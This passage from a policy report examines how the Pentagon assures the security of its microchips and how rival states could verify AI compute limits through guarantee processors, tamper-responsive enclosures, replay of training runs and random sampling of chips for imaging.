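| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Removing the manufacturer lowers the score by two points, and removing the designer lowers it by four. Rekhi and colleagues say that the scale is relative and ranks combinations without measuring the distance between them, so the larger drop does not mean that a malicious designer is twice as dangerous as a malicious manufacturer. They chose the numbers by judging what each insider knows and can do, and they suggest that other analysts build their own scales, using, for example, how long an attack takes.

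Part of that judgement is open to question. One reason is that the altered Ibex designs needed no added hardware. Another is that sharing information may matter more than the size of the group. Rekhi and colleagues argue that a larger group is more dangerous because it can insert more Trojans, so one is more likely to escape detection. But a designer could also tell an accomplice at the foundry exactly which wire to alter, who would then not have to reconstruct the netlist. Sharing information in this way could also defeat split manufacturing or a logic lock.

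The ranking is still a good reason not to spend everything on the factory. The Pentagon moved in this direction when it extended accreditation to design firms. Rekhi and colleagues also single out testing as a stage to protect, since a dishonest tester could pass chips without checking them.

### Three levels of assurance

The loss of the leading edge in 2018 pushed the Pentagon towards a different method. A 2019 law required it to set standards by January 2021 for the security of the chips it buys. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that it had missed the deadline and still not finished the standards. Officials had planned to replace security rules based on the trusted foundry with "quantitative assurance", meaning measured evidence that a chip is sound. Pentagon slides published by NIST (2023) were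 more cautious, proposing trusted suppliers where available and other methods where not.

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out the framework for this approach. It defines hardware assurance as covering only problems that come from an adversary's influence or from known weaknesses an adversary could exploit. A fault like Blackwell's low yield would not count unless somebody could exploit it.

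The framework has three levels, which depend on how much harm a failure would do:

- **Level 1:** The government loses a useful capability, but the military's essential operations continue.
- **Level 2:** The consequences are grave and essential operations may suffer, but backup systems can take over.
- **Level 3:** The failure interrupts essential operations and may threaten the country's existence.

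A weapons programme first chooses a level for the whole system and then one for each custom chip in it. In a level 3 aircraft, a chip whose failure would end the mission stays at level 3, while one whose failure would cause only an acceptable loss of performance can drop to level 2. Engineers also have to consider what an intruder could reach through the chip. The NSA's example is a simple part that manages power. It handles nothing sensitive, but someone who controlled it might be able to shut down everything else.

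For this reason, a networked component cannot have a lower assurance level than another component that trusts it or shares an unfiltered connection with it. On an AI server, the baseboard management controller would probably need the same level as the GPUs it can restart.

Five factors determine which attacks a programme should guard against. Three describe what an attack would cost the attacker, and two describe how useful it would be.

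| Factor | Easier or more useful for the attacker | Harder or less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One available way in | Several ways in, all difficult |
| Technology | Methods already public | Methods that are only feasible in principle |
| Investment | Few resources | A national priority |
| Value of the effect | Disables the system or takes control of it | Makes it work less well |
| Targetability | The attacker chooses the target and can control the effect | The attacker can hardly predict what will happen |

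A2 would rank as a serious threat on most of these factors. Its design has been public since 2016, the circuit is tiny, and an attacker can run a program to take control when they choose. Access is harder to judge. One foundry employee might be enough, but would need the layout and time to understand it. Weakening random transistors would take less knowledge, but the attacker could not tell which chips would fail or when.

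A programme that uses these factors has to state its assumptions, which is useful even if two engineers disagree about the answers, but the factors don't turn those answers into a probability. The investment an attack requires also falls over time. An attack that needed a large team when a programme chose its protections may need only one person with good software by the time the chip enters service.

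### The August 2026 reports

For four years the published instructions covered mainly FPGAs. On 25 August 2026 the NSA and JFAC's laboratories released two reports on ASICs, according to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. One catalogues threats and the other describes protections for level 1. The NSA plans two more reports for levels 2 and 3.

The catalogue sorts the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* lists four of them: design requirements, computer systems, EDA software and third-party IP. According to Rambus, the catalogue also covers the netlist, the foundry's process information, tape-out, manufacturing, packaging and the documents the user receives. A false manual could do harm if, for example, it led an engineer to leave a test port open.

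Rambus reports that programmes must still use DMEA-accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. They should also find and reduce the risks from any work done outside accredited suppliers. The level 1 report usually lists several protections against a threat, and the programme chooses between them. A programme could use images of finished chips as evidence if it has the layout file and can spare the samples.

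Security companies describe the new reports differently. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* presents the level 1 report as a set of demands. These include independent checks on licensed blocks, which designers should treat as untrusted, and a comparison of the layout with any version changed after tape-out. Rambus and IC News emphasise the choice of protections. Both descriptions could be right, because best practices become binding if a Pentagon contract requires them. PQShield and Rambus sell security products that such contracts might require.

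Letting programmes choose their protections makes sense because a small radio chip and a satellite processor have different weaknesses. But it also lets a programme under pressure pick the cheapest protection that seems to fit. How well the guidance works will depend on who reviews that choice. At the 2016 workshop, one participant complained that programme offices were lax about enforcing existing rules.

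The guidance is a poor fit for typical AI accelerators because it mainly covers packages with a single die. Rambus reports that multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside the guidance's primary scope, though parts of it may still apply. A programme could use it for one of a Blackwell GPU's compute dies, but would have to devise its own checks for the memory, the interposer and the connections between them.

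The reports also leave out firmware and software, and they mostly treat secrecy as a separate subject. An operator worried about stolen model weights would therefore need other guidance.

An even simpler obstacle is that the Pentagon would normally buy a GPU as a finished commercial product. The 2022 framework promised separate guides for such products at all three levels, but the NSA's list of published reports contains none.

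### Accreditation or evidence

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.50* (2025) now combines the two approaches. The instruction requires DMEA to provide access to trusted chips through accredited suppliers or long-term contracts, and to set criteria for using "evidence-based assurance". According to ExecutiveGov, that evidence can include a chip's security features, its test results, its supplier and the practices the supplier followed. Blessing says the aim is to give the Pentagon more ways to manage risk, particularly when it has no trusted supplier.

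Accreditation has advantages over inspection. It can deter an insider before any damage occurs, and it can help against changes that inspectors would miss, such as swapping two cells that look identical. It also protects the secrecy of a design, which no test of the finished chip can do. Its major weakness is that it covers only the suppliers who join. The Pentagon lost access to the most advanced chips because of a business decision by GlobalFoundries, without any breach of security.

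Evidence about the chip can cover suppliers that would never accept Pentagon rules, and it doesn't lose its value when a fab changes owner. But it is easy to overstate what several checks achieve together. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of Trojans in licensed blocks, and inspectors catch 80% of changes made at the foundry. A Trojan in a licensed block still has a 40% chance of getting through, because the inspectors compare the chip with a layout that already contains that block. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08) would wrongly put the chance at 8%. A programme has to establish what each check could have detected before combining the results.

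Evidence also depends on trustworthy people to keep the approved layout safe, choose the samples honestly and run the laboratory. Accrediting them would cost far less than building a trusted fab, and would be worthwhile even when a commercial foundry makes the chip.

For AI accelerators, relying on evidence looks more realistic for now than relying on an accredited supplier, which would have to match TSMC's technology and also secure the memory and packaging. But the Pentagon can't gather much of the evidence alone. It would need layouts from Nvidia and the memory makers, and as a small customer it may have to pay heavily for them or make access a condition of government support.

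## Chips that rival states could both trust: proposals for verified manufacturing

The Pentagon can choose its suppliers and, if they agree, inspect them. Two rival governments trying to limit AI development together would probably have no chip supplier that both trusted. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing used to train any one AI model, and want the chips in each country's data centres to report whether that country is keeping to the limit. American companies designed most of the leading accelerators, so China would have to rely on reports from American chips on American soil, and the United States on reports from servers that Chinese engineers can open, some of which run on Huawei processors made by a Chinese foundry.

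Rekhi and colleagues gave their highest threat score to a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together, and a government could order them to do so. The lack of trust also affects whether governments sign agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

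### An open processor next to the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate security system, called flexHEG, to AI chips. Its "guarantee processor", which has a public design, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and checks whether the accelerator's work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both chips protects them from tampering.

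Suppose the limit for one training run is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a developer uses 16,000 accelerators. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator, say 5 × 10²¹. The processors exchange encrypted, signed counts and add them, for a total of 8 × 10²⁵. They then sign a statement that the run stayed below the limit. The other government learns neither the exact total nor anything about the model.

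The count is worthless if the accelerator falsifies it. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), therefore favours a design in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. A server's network controller, which connects its accelerators to the rest of the data centre, is already in a similar position, and a different manufacturer can supply it. The guarantee processor could also check some of the accelerator's work by repeating it. A Blackwell chip has 192 computing blocks, so rechecking one of them would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If the processor chose the block at random each time, it would soon detect an accelerator that falsified much of its work.

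Petrie and Aarne's design also limits what a Trojan in the accelerator could do, because anything it sent out would have to pass through a chip that both governments had examined. But the Trojan could still hide data in output that looks normal.

In an optional version, the guarantee processor also enforces the rules. It could block a forbidden job, or stop the accelerator if the owner had not installed a required update, which might be due perhaps every three months. This is close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposed in 2025. A government that controlled the updates could shut down its rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve each rule change, but one state might then cause the same shutdown by withholding its approval, unless the rules provided for disagreements. A version that only verifies avoids this danger and leaves governments to punish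 violations.

### Designing and making the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor's design can be published without giving away many trade secrets, because the processor is small and does not need the circuits that make a GPU fast. Existing open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could be a starting point. But reading a finished design may not reveal a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards. They think engineers from both sides should design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice.

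If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. A backdoor in one would be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the duplication raises the cost of the security system from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. It also lets either side disable its rival's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. A majority vote among three processors would help, but both sides would have to trust the supplier of the third.

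During manufacturing, inspectors from each bloc would be in the plant at all times, and the machines would need their authorisation to make any other design. Staff would send finished chips to randomly chosen test sites, so that a saboteur could not direct altered ones to a friendly tester. Customers would also receive chips selected at random. About one in 1,000 devices would undergo much more extensive testing, including detailed imaging for at least some.

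These proposals need the cooperation of a few private companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names Nvidia and TSMC as the essential ones. Another foundry could make the guarantee processor if it were on a separate chip, which would reduce dependence on TSMC, but Nvidia would probably still have to help connect that chip to its GPUs.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That date looks unrealistic for a version built into the accelerator, because they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if Nvidia had started in April 2025, the replacement would take until the end of 2028 at the earliest. A unit added to existing servers could be ready sooner but would be easier to disconnect.

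### Keeping people out of the box

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether governments want to verify past work or guarantee a promise about future work. For past work, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. Seals and cameras might be enough, because an operator would struggle to open thousands of servers without leaving a trace. A promise about future work requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases the keys or disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. Otherwise, a government could openly remove the guarantee processors and carry on.

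One design has a fine mesh of conducting wire in the enclosure wall. The device calculates its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes those properties and so destroys the key. The design needs no battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for equipment that protects cryptographic keys. They did not know whether any would withstand an attack by a government laboratory. An AI accelerator would be harder to enclose because it gives off so much heat.

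### Stricter checks for the chips that matter most

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how outsiders could check the making of advanced chips. It covers threats from design through manufacturing and finds that no existing countermeasure it reviews gives enough protection alone. It therefore recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage.

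This differs from the tiered screening that Thummala and colleagues propose, which uses a quick power measurement to choose which devices go to the laboratory. Screening for suspicious devices works poorly when a government has built the Trojan to look normal. Under an AI agreement, ranking by importance would presumably put the guarantee processor at the top, and inspectors would examine samples of it even if nothing seemed wrong.

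Ilhan and colleagues also argue that neutral verification authorities, and ways of sharing data without exposing secrets, could help overcome the industry's secrecy. They hope this would allow even geopolitical rivals to cooperate. But a neutral body could be hard to find, because many of the countries with the necessary expertise, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are close American partners.

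### Doubts about trusting the chip

Baker, Kulp and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of relying on AI chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. They think security features built into accelerators could eventually give the most precise evidence of what a chip has done, but they doubt that the features in current or next-generation chips would hold up against a determined state.

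A government inspecting a chip may trust neither its designer nor its manufacturer. Flaws in the silicon, and in some start-up firmware, can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG).

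Chipmakers also have to trade security against performance, and customers mostly pay for performance. A company that removed fast, complicated circuits to make its accelerator easier to audit would probably lose sales, although an open design is not necessarily slower. A separate guarantee processor is more practical because it can be simple without slowing the main calculations much. It still has to keep up with the accelerator's data traffic, and the more work it rechecks, the faster and more complex it has to be.

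*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that without verified hardware, every other layer of AI governance rests on an "unverifiable foundation". That claim is too strong, because some methods still work when the accelerator is compromised.

### Checking the work from outside

A government could check a rival's training run by having part of it repeated on other hardware. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Chinese inspectors, for example, could pick a checkpoint at random from an American run and repeat the next stretch of training with the same data and settings. If the result is close to the next checkpoint, that part of the record is probably genuine. The inspectors would also check that training began from random weights. Otherwise the developer could pass off one large run as several small ones, each starting where the last ended.

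The developer would not want to send its weights to China, so the repeat would take place in a jointly secured data centre. Chinese staff would supply and guard the computers. American staff would control the building, block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device. Ideally, the only information to leave the site would be whether the results matched.

This moves the hardware problem to a much smaller building but doesn't remove it. If China used its own chips, the inspectors would have to allow for rounding differences, which might hide cheating. If China used Nvidia GPUs, a hidden circuit could make false records appear to match. Baker and colleagues suggest also running converted code on hardware the inspectors trust. For very small samples, the inspectors could simulate the GPU in software, but one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed put the computational overhead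 at around 10,000 times.

Inspectors can't find a job the developer left out by repeating the declared ones, so they also need to account for the chips' time. Suppose 10,000 accelerators run for 100 days, for a total of 24 million chip-hours. If power meters show that the chips were busy throughout but the declared jobs account for only 22.8 million chip-hours, the remaining 1.2 million would be enough to run 500 accelerators for the whole period.

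Real measurements would be harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations might actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵. This discrepancy could make an honest developer look guilty or give a dishonest one an excuse. Baker and colleagues consider outside measurement suitable mainly when a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter.

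Inspectors could also attach recording devices, called network taps, to the cables between servers. A tap recording 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the traffic. Reading encrypted traffic would require the keys.

Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of accelerators (128 per group, for example) with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the far larger volume of data that the groups would have to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which weakens this approach.

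| Method | What both sides still have to trust | Development time, as Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and the plants that made them | 2–5 years |
| Repeating samples of work | The computers in the jointly secured data centre | 1–6 years for the data centre |
| Power meters and network taps | The devices and the computers that analyse their data | 1–3 years for the devices |
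| Limits on connections | Cables, switches and cameras | 1–2 years |

Meters and taps are much simpler than GPUs, so both governments could examine them more thoroughly. They might need millions of these devices, though, and would have to make sure that none contained a hidden transmitter. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a similar system that operators could add to existing hardware. He presents it as a draft and invites specialists to point out mistakes.

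To find a secret data centre, governments would have to track chips from the factory and rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because none of these devices would detect one. Baker and colleagues note that hundreds of people work on a leading AI model, which makes a violation hard to hide, though automation could reduce that number.

### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose the two governments have ordered a million guarantee processors, each a separate 4 mm² chip made on a 28-nanometre process. American and Chinese engineers wrote the RTL code together and produced the netlist and layout in the same room. Both governments kept a copy of the layout file, which is the reference for the inspection, and published its hash so that neither can later substitute another version.

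The foundry's cell library is confidential, so a few engineers from each side study the drawings at the foundry's offices and exclude cells that look alike under a microscope. SkyWater's library is published, but it is for an older process that would make the processor slower.

To let the two governments choose chips for inspection, the plant registers every finished chip under a number from 0 to 999,999. Each government then picks a secret random number in the same range and publishes its hash, which prevents it from changing the number later. After both hashes are published, the governments reveal their numbers and add them. If the American number is 618,204 and the Chinese one is 907,355, the sum is 1,525,559, and subtracting a million gives chip 525,559. Neither government can steer the choice, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. If one refuses to reveal its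 number, the inspection counts as failed. They repeat this until they have 1,000 chips for extensive electrical testing, and then pick 40 of those for imaging.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a draft on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, also suggests mixing in some deliberately altered chips without telling the inspectors which ones they are. If the inspectors missed them, a clean result for the other chips would deserve little trust.

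An American and a Chinese laboratory each receive 20 chips to image, while observers from the other side watch. Before the laboratory destroys a chip, the chip proves its identity with a signed reply. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* includes the link between a key and the expected hardware in what a user has to verify. But a partly dissolved chip can no longer sign, so a laboratory could swap in an altered die and accuse the other side of sabotage. The observers therefore have to keep the chip in sight from the signature to the last picture.

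At the speed of the Bochum tests, each chip would take about six days. A laboratory with five microscopes would need 25 days for its 20 chips.

The laboratories exchange their pictures, and each compares all 40 chips with the agreed layout. If they disagree about a cell, they check whether the other chips show the same difference, which would suggest a mask change rather than a speck of dust.

The inspection is much less likely to catch a change made to only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that picking one chip in 1,000 for testing has a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If only 40 of the sampled chips are imaged, the chance of imaging a compromised one falls to about 4%. Imaging all 1,000 sampled chips would take 125 days with 50 microscopes, which two governments could afford. Even then, the chance would be about 1% if only ten chips were altered.

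Whether ten compromised chips matter depends on the violation. A large secret training run would need thousands of them, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. A sampling plan that is adequate for enforcing a limit on training could therefore do very little to protect a model's weights from theft.

### If the layout stays secret

Suppose the governments rely on the security circuits inside an Nvidia GPU, and Nvidia refuses to show China the layout. The Chinese laboratory can still choose GPUs at random and photograph them, but it can compare the pictures only with other GPUs made from the same masks. Publishing a hash of the layout file would not help much, because the hash would not reveal what the file contains.

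A neutral laboratory could keep Nvidia's layout file in a sealed room, compare it with pictures of the manufactured chip and announce only whether they matched. Even if China trusted the laboratory and its computers, a match would mainly reassure it that the foundry had followed the layout. Chinese engineers could find a backdoor in the layout only by studying the design, which Nvidia wants to prevent.

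Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm companies less than they fear, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology. A country that owns the GPUs can also reconstruct part of the design by photographing them. But a complete, labelled set of files would save a competitor years of work, and the American government would probably forbid Nvidia to hand them over. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly distinguishes low-sensitivity data such as road traffic patterns, which a verification scheme can reasonably cover, from state secrets, for which such a scheme may be impractical.

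Nvidia could disclose the design of only the block that holds the keys and signs reports. Inspectors could then confirm that the block matched this design, but it might be a decoy, with another circuit elsewhere on the die signing the reports. To rule that out, they would have to trace the block's connections through the rest of the GPU, which would mean examining the secret layout.
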